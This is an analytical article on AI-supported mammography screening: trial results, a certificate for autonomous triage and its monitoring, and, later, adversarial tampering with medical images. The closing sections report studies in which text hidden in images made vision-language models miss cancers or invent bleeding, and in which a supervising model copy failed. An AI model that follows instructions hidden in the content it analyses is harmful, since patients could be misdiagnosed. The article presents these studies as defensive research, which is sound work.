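The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI in actual screening rather than in a laboratory. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to screening with or without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

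In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading, which implies that nearly nine in ten of that group's mammograms had only one reader.

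The table combines the counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) with the figures for dense breasts from Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026).

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
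| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Sensitivity, extremely dense breasts | 71.1% | 60% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main test was whether AI-supported screening led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was below 1.20, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. If each group had had 88 interval cancers, the interval would have run from about 0.74 to 1.34, and AI-supported screening would have failed.

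The press reported that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. The trial did not establish this, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance (P = 0.41). A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls the reduction nonsignificant, and Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the trial to show superiority.

A margin of 20% could also allow a large increase in avoidable misses. If only about a quarter of interval cancers are misses that a reader could have avoided, an 18% rise in all interval cancers, which the confidence interval still allows, could mean about 70% more avoidable misses. The trial makes such a large increase unlikely but does not exclude it.

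### Where the extra sensitivity came from

Sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points, which is harder to attribute to chance (P = 0.031). But radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Finding extra cancers raises sensitivity even if none of them would have surfaced before the next screening. If the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so more than two-thirds of the gain doesn't depend on any reduction in interval cancers.

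Cancers like some of the other 65 may also have been present in the control group but not found by the time of the next screening round. Finding them earlier could help those women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating those is a harm of screening. The next rounds should help to distinguish earlier detection from unnecessary detection, because finding cancers earlier ought to leave fewer to find later.

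The results by type of cancer are encouraging. Sensitivity was higher in the AI group for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, 43 against 59, although a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven. Sensitivity was also higher in dense breasts, where normal tissue can hide a tumour. These results show no sign of the pattern in the Danish chest X-ray study, where the software's misses were the more dangerous ones.

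Gommers and colleagues cannot say which part of the new procedure helped, because it combined two changes. Removing the second reader from low-scoring mammograms could only cause cancers to be missed, while the score and the marks could help the remaining reader find more. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers in Norwegian data. Under MASAI's rules, a single reader would have read the other 12.9%, and some of those cancers might have been missed.

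A newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers but only 44.5% of interval cancers. The old version gave it to 45.0% of interval cancers. The upgrade improved performance on cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not on those they missed. A programme that tested the new version only on screen-detected cancers would wrongly conclude that it was also better on hard cases.

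Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, point out that double reading, the trial's comparison, is unblinded in this part of Sweden, so the second radiologist can know what the first one decided. Two independent readers, as in Germany, might have been harder to match.

### Radiologists who chose when to use the software

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was more than four times as large as MASAI but was not randomized. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists screened 463,094 women at 12 sites. They decided for each examination whether to use software made by the Berlin company Vara, which employed some of the study's researchers. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists used the software.

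The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged one of these harmless, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The researchers count all 204 as cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

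Radiologists could choose which software to use for each examination, which was a serious problem because it left the two groups with different mixes of cases. The "normal" tag was visible in the list of waiting examinations, and some radiologists read the tagged ones with the AI software, then switched to their old software for the rest because it had useful features for examining suspicious images, such as enlarging all four views together. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had the tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group, and the control group had a larger share of the suspicious cases.

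The researchers had to change their analysis plan. In effect, their new method compared examinations that had the same tag and the same pair of radiologists, and gave most weight to pairs who used both kinds of software about equally often. The adjustment made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
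| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The increase in detection was about 8% before adjustment and 17.6% after it (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The finding that AI did not increase recalls depends entirely on the adjustment, because the AI group had 16% more recalls before it. Adjusting was clearly right, but the method could account only for whether an examination had the "normal" tag. It could not account for a radiologist choosing the old software because an image looked worrying in some other way. When the researchers tested the method on a comparison where AI should have made no difference, it gave a reassuringly small difference of 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a sizeable bias could remain.

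The kinds of cancer also differ from those in MASAI. After adjustment, cancers in situ accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Radiologists in the AI group found fewer of the most abnormal-looking invasive cancers (grade 3), 0.6 per 1,000 against 0.8. This was one of many subgroup comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance, or radiologists may have moved the most suspicious images to their old software. Data on interval cancers would help show whether the AI group missed some grade 3 cancers, but the study had not yet followed the women for long enough.

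*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a smaller British study of 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. GEMINI kept double reading for everyone and added the software afterwards. The software flagged 1,345 women whom the two readers had not recalled. After another look, staff recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. The researchers then simulated replacing the second reader with the software whenever the software and the first reader agreed that a woman needed no recall. Combined with the extra check, this would have increased detection by 10.4% and reduced reading by up to 31%. These women's interval cancers are not yet known either.

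### Replacing one reader or both

MASAI is good evidence that a programme like Sweden's can drop the second reader for most women if the remaining radiologist uses the software. The other studies also support this, but less strongly, because none has reported interval cancers. MASAI tested one software product on one make of mammography machine with fairly experienced radiologists, so results elsewhere could differ a great deal. Ciurescu and colleagues estimate that the area under the curve for such software in a new programme could plausibly range from 0.73 to 0.96, so each programme needs to test the software on its own mammograms first. Schiaffino and colleagues suggest that AI could at least partly replace one of two readers, provided it is closely monitored and radiologists can overrule it.

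The result does not apply where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, as in much of the United States, because removing that reader would leave none. Jessie Gommers, the trial's first author, told ecancer that the trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram. The AI group had 82 interval cancers even though a radiologist looked at every image, including those with the lowest scores. The trial did not measure how many more there would have been if nobody had looked.

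ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, came closer to testing software alone. Ciurescu and colleagues report that software as the only initial reader found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). But two radiologists had also read every mammogram, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that when the software flagged one, radiologists discussed it before anyone recalled the woman. Human review therefore still protected women from the software's misses and false alarms.

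Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. The AI group would have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found among 154,891 tagged examinations.

An unassisted radiologist might have found more than 20 cancers. In the control group, radiologists working without the AI software found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that would have had the tag. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The tag may have made radiologists less attentive, but they recalled women with tagged examinations slightly more often in the AI group than in the control group, so chance or the choice of software may explain the gap instead.

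Missing even 36 cancers would be a small loss compared with the 204 diagnosed after safety-net alerts. This is the most favourable evidence in these studies for removing both readers from the clearest cases, but it was calculated from examinations that radiologists had read. A trial that tested this step by comparing interval cancer rates would need about a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10% rise, assuming the true rates were equal and close to the rate in MASAI's control group.

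## Mammograms cleared with no radiologist: the Córdoba trial and the 2026 European certificate

A Spanish trial called AITIC studied the same step with 31,301 women instead of two million. It needed fewer women because the researchers put every woman's mammogram through both procedures and compared the cancers found at screening, without waiting for interval cancers. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists had 63.6% less reading when software cleared the lowest-risk mammograms, and that the programme found more cancers. Six months later, Vara, which makes the software used in PRAIM, obtained the first European certificate for software that clears mammograms with no radiologist.

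### Both procedures for every woman

The trial ran in the screening unit in Córdoba from March 2022 to January 2024. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each examination independently and without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara (the software used in MASAI, in the same version) scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations scored 1 to 7 counted as normal with no reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial, gives these results:

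| | Double reading without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The AI strategy had to pass two non-inferiority tests against double reading, finding at most 5% fewer cancers and recalling at most 5% more women (both relative margins). It passed the first, finding 15.2% more cancers (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), but failed the second, recalling 14.8% more women (9.0% to 20.6%). Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the recall rate was non-inferior, but the study's abstract states that it was not.

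The percentages imply about 220 extra recalls and 30 extra cancers, or roughly one cancer for every seven extra recalls, which is about the usual yield. If radiologists had only become quicker to recall women, that yield would probably have been lower, so the software seems to have helped them recognize more cancers. But the AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers (about 16) and 35% more cancers in situ (about 14), so nearly half of the extra cancers might never have spread.

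Results also differed by type of image. About 55% of the women had ordinary 2D mammograms, and the others had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a 3D image. With 2D images, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled an extra 1.3% of them. With 3D images, the detection and recall rates stayed about the same. Nearly all of the 30 extra cancers therefore came from 2D images.

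### The cancers in the unread group

The two procedures together found 252 cancers. Double reading missed 54 of them and the AI strategy missed 24. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares the 54 with only the 11 cancers in examinations that the software had cleared. This leaves out the other 13 cancers that the AI strategy missed, where radiologists using the software read the examinations and did not recall the women.

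For a programme deciding whether to stop reading the cleared examinations, the most important figure is the 11 cancers among the 19,917 unread examinations. That is 0.55 per 1,000, or about one in 1,800. The 95% confidence interval is 0.28 to 0.99, so the true rate could be nearly one per 1,000.

Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in 3D examinations. The reductions in reading for each type of image imply about 9,150 unread 3D examinations and 10,760 unread 2D ones, so the miss rate was about 1.0 per 1,000 in 3D and 0.2 in 2D, with upper bounds of about 1.9 and 0.7. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about three times in 100. The software may be weaker on 3D images, or radiologists may find subtle cancers in 3D that nobody would have seen in 2D. Elías-Cabot and colleagues call for more studies of AI in 3D screening.

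*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation using 30,724 3D examinations. Sending only the higher-scoring examinations to a radiologist would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. By comparison, the 11 cancers in Córdoba were 5.6% of those that double reading found.

ScreenPoint Medical quotes the researchers' ethical argument that radiologists miss more cancers without AI support than the software misses alone. This argument combines giving radiologists AI support with leaving low-scoring examinations unread, although a programme could make either change separately. Nobody read the low-scoring examinations in the AI strategy, so all 54 of the cancers that only it found came from examinations that radiologists read with the software's help. A programme that gave radiologists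 this help and kept reading the low-scoring examinations would have found about 239 cancers. Leaving those examinations unread finds 11 fewer, and its only advantage over that programme is the saved work.

### Cancers that neither procedure found

Radiologists in the Córdoba trial also read the mammograms that the software cleared, and the programme could recall a woman if they saw something suspicious. Doctors diagnosed the 11 cancers this way. The trial therefore simulated the removal of human review. It shows which cancers radiologists would no longer have found, but not how many of those would have been detected before the next screening, or how much they would have grown by then.

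The trial did not compare interval cancers either. Every woman had been through both procedures, so a later cancer could not count against only one of them. Interval cancers can still show how many cancers in the unread group both the software and the radiologists missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Transpara on 117,709 old 2D examinations from Norway. Radiologists had found 737 cancers in these examinations, and another 200 had appeared as interval cancers. The table shows how many of each would have been in the unread group at three cut-offs. The Córdoba trial used version 1.7.

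| Scores left unread | Share of examinations | Cancers radiologists found, version 1.7 | Interval cancers, version 1.7 | Cancers radiologists found, version 2.1 | Interval cancers, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | about 49% | 17 | 39 | 4 | 35 |
| 1 to 7 | 68% | 32 | 61 | 10 | 67 |
| 1 to 9 | about 90% | 95 | 110 | 48 | 111 |

At the Córdoba cut-off, the older version would have missed 32 cancers that radiologists had found, or 0.40 per 1,000 unread examinations. The 61 interval cancers add another 0.76 per 1,000. A woman whose mammogram nobody read would have had about a 1.2 in 1,000 chance of having a cancer that radiologists would have found or one that appeared within two years. Having two radiologists read it would have reduced that chance to about 0.8 in 1,000.

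If all 32 had become interval cancers, the programme's total would have risen 16%, from 200 to 232. That is below the 20% margin in MASAI, though that margin was wide.

Raising the cut-off from 5 to 7 leaves about 1,500 more examinations unread for each extra cancer missed, but raising it from 7 to 9 leaves only about 400 more. Ciurescu and colleagues therefore describe the workload saving as a setting the operator chooses, not a property of the software. Even a lower cut-off would not have caught every missed cancer, because version 1.7 gave five of the 32 cancers a score of 1, the lowest possible.

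With version 2.1, only 10 of the cancers that radiologists detected would have been on unread mammograms, which reduces the harm of removing review by about two-thirds. The Norwegian images all came from one make of machine. Larsen and colleagues also excluded women whom the programme had recalled because of symptoms or inadequate images, and a programme that leaves mammograms unread needs another way to identify these problems.

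### What it costs to read them

In Córdoba, readers found 11 cancers in the cleared examinations after nearly 40,000 readings, or one for every 3,600 readings. DERM's second readers would find about one for every 280 reviews. According to ScreenPoint Medical, only one of the two standard readers had spotted 10 of the 11 cancers (91%). A single reader would therefore have found about six of them on average, with half the readings, and a programme that moved from one reader for these women to none would lose roughly that many.

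Radiologists also read low-scoring examinations faster. In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues measured an average of 39 seconds for examinations tagged "normal" and 67 seconds for the others. If the same was true in Córdoba, cutting readings by 63.6% would roughly halve reading time, and finding each of the 11 cancers took about 39 hours of a radiologist's work.

Reading these examinations also causes false alarms. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 3,067 women whose examinations had the "normal" tag, and 45 of them (1.5%) had cancer, compared with 17% of the other women recalled.

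Many programmes would still accept a week of a radiologist's time and 67 unnecessary recalls to find one breast cancer. But if radiologists are scarce, the same work could do more good elsewhere. Standard double reading in Córdoba found one cancer for every 316 readings. The 3,600 readings needed to find one cancer among low-scoring examinations could therefore find about 11 among women who aren't yet screened, if cancer is as common in them as in the women screened in Córdoba. These women include those in their forties and early seventies, whom guidelines now also recommend screening, although cancer is less common in the younger group.

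### What Vara's certificate permits

Transpara's European certificate does not cover clearing mammograms without a radiologist, which ScreenPoint Medical describes as an investigational use, but Vara's certificate does. VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026) reproduces the company's press release of 2 September. Vara's software may report an examination without a radiologist reading it if it classifies the examination as clearly normal. At least one radiologist must read every other examination.

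The certificate applies only to organised population screening, so the software may not clear a woman who comes to a clinic with a lump. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, Vara has not named the body that assessed the software. No programme has to let it clear mammograms alone, and whether any can will depend on national guidelines. Vara does not expect programmes to start at once.

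Requiring "at least one radiologist" is less strict than the Córdoba protocol, in which two radiologists read every examination the software had not cleared. A programme that met only this minimum would remove both readers from the examinations the software cleared and one reader from all the others. Vara had already obtained a certificate in October 2025 for its software to act as an independent second reader. In MASAI, by contrast, two radiologists read the highest-scoring examinations, which contained most of the cancers.

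### Monitoring and the evidence from PRAIM

Vara credits the certificate largely to ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), which monitors the software at each site. ATMON sets the site's operating point and tracks changes in mammography machines, the technical state of the system, daily performance signals, and rates of cancer detection and recall. If any of these moves outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara gives no figures for the limits in its announcement.

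The company argues that software should be judged by its current performance in real use rather than its past performance in a study. The software's accuracy can change when a screening programme buys new machines, opens new sites or invites older women. In an accompanying post, the company compares the triage software to an autopilot, with ATMON alerting radiologists when to take back control.

The Next Web criticizes Vara for citing PRAIM as evidence for the certificate, because radiologists in PRAIM still read every examination. MedTech Dive reports that Vara paid for the study.

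PRAIM is still relevant because radiologists read the tagged examinations, so it shows how many cancers they would have missed by leaving those examinations unread. They found 45 cancers among 262,055 tagged examinations, or 0.17 per 1,000, which is about the same as the rate for 2D images in Córdoba but based on far more women. However, some of the radiologists had seen the "normal" tag and may have looked less carefully. PRAIM also included only 2D images, while Vara's product is certified for both 2D and 3D, according to the press release. Córdoba's 3D results came from a different product, but they are a reason to test Vara's software on 3D images before any site stops having radiologists read them.

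Some of the missing evidence should be obtainable. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years, and by February 2026 three years had passed for the last of them. Counting interval cancers among the tagged examinations would show how many cancers both the software and the radiologists had missed.

Vara is right that one past study cannot guarantee accuracy at a new site. But monitoring only shows whether performance has changed, so someone must first establish that the starting level was acceptable. Monitoring also depends on information that is lost when radiologists stop reading the cleared images.

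### How long a doubled miss rate would go unnoticed

While radiologists read every mammogram, a cancer in one the software would have cleared is found within weeks. Once they stop reading the mammograms it clears, that cancer is found only when the woman notices a lump or a later screening detects it.

Suppose a site clears 20,000 examinations a year, almost exactly as many as Córdoba did, and gets the same results. Each year it finds 228 cancers and misses 11 others, among the cleared examinations, that two radiologists would have found. Then a change, such as a new type of X-ray detector, raises the number of these missed cancers from 11 to 22.

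If the new detector lowered scores in general, the share of examinations cleared might rise from 64% to 67%, which the site could see within about a month. But if the change affected only a rare type of cancer, 11 more missed cancers would raise the share cleared by less than 0.04 percentage points.

The site could also track how many cancers it finds among the examinations radiologists still read. That number would fall from 228 to 217, but chance can easily move it by 15 in either direction from year to year. The same problem would affect ATMON's cancer detection signal at a site of this size.

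Interval cancers among the cleared women are a more direct sign, but most of them would have occurred even if radiologists had read the mammograms. At the Norwegian rate, about 15 of the women cleared each year would develop one of these unpreventable interval cancers. Nobody knows how many of the 11 missed cancers would also surface before the next screening. If half did, the annual number of interval cancers would rise from about 21 to 26.

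The table shows roughly how long a site would take to have an 80% chance of noticing the doubling, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. These times are for a site that knows its normal rates exactly and where nothing else changes, so the real times would be longer.

| What the site watches | Time to notice a doubled miss rate |
|---|---|
| Cancers found among examinations still read | about 11 years |
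| Interval cancers among cleared women | about 6½ years |
| A random 10% of cleared examinations, re-read | about 8 years |
| A random 25% of cleared examinations, re-read | about 3 years |
| All cleared examinations, re-read | about 10 months |

The second figure includes two years of waiting for interval cancers to appear. It falls to about three and a half years if all the missed cancers surface within those two years, and rises to about 17 if only a quarter do. In six and a half years, the site would miss about 70 more cancers than before the change.

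If the software were as good as Vara's appeared to be in PRAIM and the other assumptions stayed the same, a site relying on interval cancers alone would take nearly 40 years to notice that its missed cancers had doubled. This delay is less alarming than it sounds because the doubling would add only three or four missed cancers a year.

Large failures are much easier to detect. If the miss rate rose tenfold, the number of cancers found among the other examinations would fall by more than 40%, and the site would probably notice within two months. A system like ATMON can therefore protect women from a sudden breakdown, but at a single site it would probably take years to detect a doubling of the miss rate.

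Pooling results helps when the same fault affects every site. Vara states that its customers screen more than 250,000 women a month. If all of them used autonomous triage and the software cleared 57% of examinations, as in PRAIM, it would clear about 140,000 a month. About five months of screening would then be enough to detect a doubling of even Vara's low miss rate, though the interval cancers would still take up to two years to appear. The software may have changed by then, since Vara updated its AI models three times during the 20 months of PRAIM. Pooling would also hide a fault at one site with an unusual machine.

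When the software changes, a programme can avoid waiting by running the old and new versions on the same archived mammograms, for which the outcomes are already known, as Larsen and colleagues did. If an update had doubled the cancers in the unread group from 32 to 64, they would have seen it before any woman depended on the new version. However, an archive cannot reveal a problem with a new machine, because the archived images come from the old one.

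### Re-reading a random sample

If the site sent 10% of its cleared examinations to two radiologists, it would use 4,000 of the 40,000 readings saved each year. The radiologists would find about one cancer a year at the original miss rate and about two if that rate doubled. One extra cancer in a year could be chance. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling, radiologists would need to re-read about 16,000 examinations, which would take about eight years with a 10% sample.

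A random sample nevertheless has two advantages over waiting for interval cancers. Doctors can confirm a finding within weeks, and the sample directly measures how many cancers radiologists would have found. Interval cancers measure this poorly. In the Norwegian data, the newer software reduced the number of cancers found by radiologists in the unread group from 32 to 10, but interval cancers in that group rose from 61 to 67.

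Choosing the sample by score would not help much. With version 1.7, the cancers that the Norwegian radiologists found were spread across the low scores, at 0.5 per 1,000 examinations scored 7 and 0.3 per 1,000 scored 1. Re-reading only the examinations just below the cut-off would therefore overlook many of the missed cancers.

Radiologists should not know which examinations belong to the sample. Evans and colleagues' experiment with rare cancers suggests that they would probably search less carefully if they knew that the software had cleared a batch and that only one examination in 1,800 would show cancer. If the sample were mixed into the ordinary list, where about one examination in 50 showed cancer in Córdoba, it would get the same attention as the rest.

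Sites can also pool these samples. Twenty sites that each re-read 2,000 examinations a year would reach 16,000 in about five months, soon enough to detect a fault they share while the same version of the software was still in use. A single site would still need about eight years to reach 16,000 on its own.

A site that finds a fault needs enough radiologists to respond. In Córdoba, returning to full double reading would nearly triple the work, from about 23,000 readings a year to 63,000, and a programme that had cut its staff could not do this immediately. The site should also recheck the images it had already cleared, because the mammograms are still on file and some of the missed cancers may still be small. Rereading a year's 20,000 cleared examinations would take two readers about 430 hours in total.

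## Tampered medical images: whether doctors or software are fooled

A new X-ray detector may double a classifier's misses by accident, whereas someone who alters an image to cause a wrong answer can keep trying until an alteration works. Sensitivity and specificity are averages over the cases clinics ordinarily see, so they do not measure how often such a person would succeed.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) on three classifiers they had trained on public images. (*Science* published a later version of their argument in 2019.) The table shows how often each classifier was right. All the alterations were too faint for a person to see.

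| Classifier | Unaltered images | Altered by someone with access to the classifier | Altered by someone without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Collapsed lung | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Melanoma | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

Of the three classifiers, the melanoma classifier was the least accurate on unaltered images but the most resistant to tampering by someone without access to it. Three classifiers are too few to establish a pattern, but higher accuracy on unaltered images did not guarantee more resistance.

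### Who would gain, and what access they would need

Most of Finlayson and colleagues' examples are about money, and all are hypothetical. American dermatologists usually earn more when they perform more procedures, and one in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. An insurer might respond to such fraud by requiring a classifier to confirm that each lesion needs surgery. A dishonest dermatologist could then alter the photographs before submitting them.

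| Who | What they want | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor paid per procedure | Confirmation of disease that isn't there | Takes and submits the images |
| Company testing a drug | Tumours that seem to shrink | Handles the trial's scans |
| Insurer | Fewer patients who qualify for costly surgery | Handles images before the classifier reads them |
| Patient | A disability payment or damages in court | Has a copy of their own image |
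| Outsider or hospital employee | Ransom, sabotage or harm to one patient | Must reach images inside the hospital's network |

The first four may have legitimate access to the images, so a hospital cannot stop them by keeping intruders out. Intruders are also a realistic threat. In a security test reported in *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues intercepted and changed scans on a working hospital's network.

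The motive for fraud is weak in the screening programmes described so far. A nurse who photographs a mole for DERM, for example, gains nothing if the software wrongly discharges the patient. The motive is much stronger when a payment depends on the classifier's result.

Under selective automation, doctors read only the images that the software flags, so they review images altered to add disease but not images altered to hide it. Even that review fails if the doctor reading the image is the one committing the fraud.

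### Changes too faint to see

Some alterations mislead software but leave the image looking the same to a person. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Foote, Asif and colleagues, 2021) tested a pathologist on 20 images of breast tissue containing tumour cells and on altered copies of them. In two sets of readings, the pathologist recognised the tumour in 17 and 18 of the originals, and in 18 of the altered copies both times.

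The software misclassified all 20 altered copies, but only because the researchers had picked images whose altered copies fooled it. A separate test gives a fairer figure. When the same alteration was applied to 376 images that the software had classified correctly, it missed the tumour in 319 of them (85%).

The study was very small, with one pathologist and 20 images, but an invisible change was unlikely to affect the pathologist much. Human review is a good safeguard here as long as the reviewer examines the image before seeing the software's answer. Otherwise, automation bias could lead the reviewer to accept a wrong answer.

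Finlayson and colleagues point out that a dishonest doctor could get past even a careful reviewer by altering only images of borderline cases. Experts often disagree on these cases anyway, so a reviewer who disagreed with the software would have no reason to suspect tampering.

### False findings that convince doctors

Other alterations change what the image appears to show. Mirsky and colleagues gave three radiologists 80 lung CT scans to diagnose, without mentioning that 60 of them contained alterations. The researchers had added cancers to 30 scans and removed them from another 30. Software that had won a million-dollar competition for detecting lung cancer judged the same scans. These are the numbers of wrong diagnoses:

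| Scans | Three radiologists | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added (30) | 29, 30 and 30 | 30 |
| Cancer removed (30) | 28, 27 and 26 | 26 |
| Unaltered (20) | 1, 0 and 0 | 0 |

The paper's summary gives slightly higher rates of being fooled by removed cancers, 94% for the radiologists and 100% for the software. By either set of figures, the radiologists did hardly any better than the software. They thought that about a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist noticed anything odd, which was some noise where a cancer had been.

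The researchers then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The radiologists still diagnosed 60% of the added cancers as real and cleared 87% of the patients whose cancers the researchers had removed. These percentages are rough, because with five scans of each kind they correspond to 9 and 13 of 15 judgments. But it makes sense that the warning helped more with added cancers, since a suspicious radiologist can examine an odd-looking tumour more closely but has little to examine when a tumour has been removed. The warned radiologists also mistook some genuine findings for fakes.

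Detection depends partly on the quality of the alteration. When Mirsky and colleagues showed one of the radiologists cruder fakes, the radiologist recognised all ten but also called three of ten genuine cancers fake.

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger experiment with mammograms. The software correctly classified 363 of 438 original images. After the researchers added or removed signs of cancer, it misdiagnosed 251 of those 363 (69%). It missed the cancer in 42 of the 44 images where signs had been removed and reported cancer in 209 of the 319 where signs had been added. The software was weak, having found only 44 of the 74 cancers in the original images, so a commercial product might behave differently.

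Five breast imaging specialists then looked at a mixture of real and altered mammograms. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. After studying 100 pairs of real and altered images, they judged a new set:

| Reader (years of experience) | Altered images recognised, before and after training | Real images accepted as real, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
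| 2 (13) | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

After the training, readers on average recognised 49% of altered images, up from 46%, but accepted only 78% of real ones as real, down from 83%. Two readers improved considerably, but such training is not a dependable defence.

Zhou and colleagues' results do not show whether the software or the specialists were easier to mislead, because the software had to make a diagnosis while the specialists only had to judge whether each image was real. A specialist who accepted an altered image as real would probably have made the diagnosis it was altered to suggest, but the study did not test this.

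### Text hidden in images

General-purpose AI models that read both pictures and text can also be fooled by words inside an image, which they may treat as instructions. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four such models on 18 images of confirmed cancers. The models missed between 17% and 41% of the cancers without hidden instructions, and between 57% and 92% with them. Some of the hidden text was too small or faint for a person to notice easily.

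Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, found similar effects in 100 clips of surgical video. Misleading text throughout a clip reduced the best model's accuracy from 80% to 50% and another's from 65% to 24%. The text could make the models miss bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact rates are out of date.

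A surgeon or radiologist can still see the bleeding or the tumour, so human review should help here, as it does with faint changes. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people double-check critical decisions. A second AI check is less reassuring, because in their tests, having a second copy of the model supervise the first did not solve the problem for three of the four models. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) reports that two software checks on the same altered skin image were both wrong and agreed in 55% of cases.

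Current models can also appear to resist tampering because they report lesions that are not visible in the image. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. On 20 images where specialists agreed the lesion was gone, the models still reported it 43% of the time. If someone had erased those lesions to hide a disease, the models would often have given the right diagnosis without any visible sign of the disease. They also reported findings in 9% to 31% of images that had never contained any.

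### Whether radiologists can recognise generated X-rays

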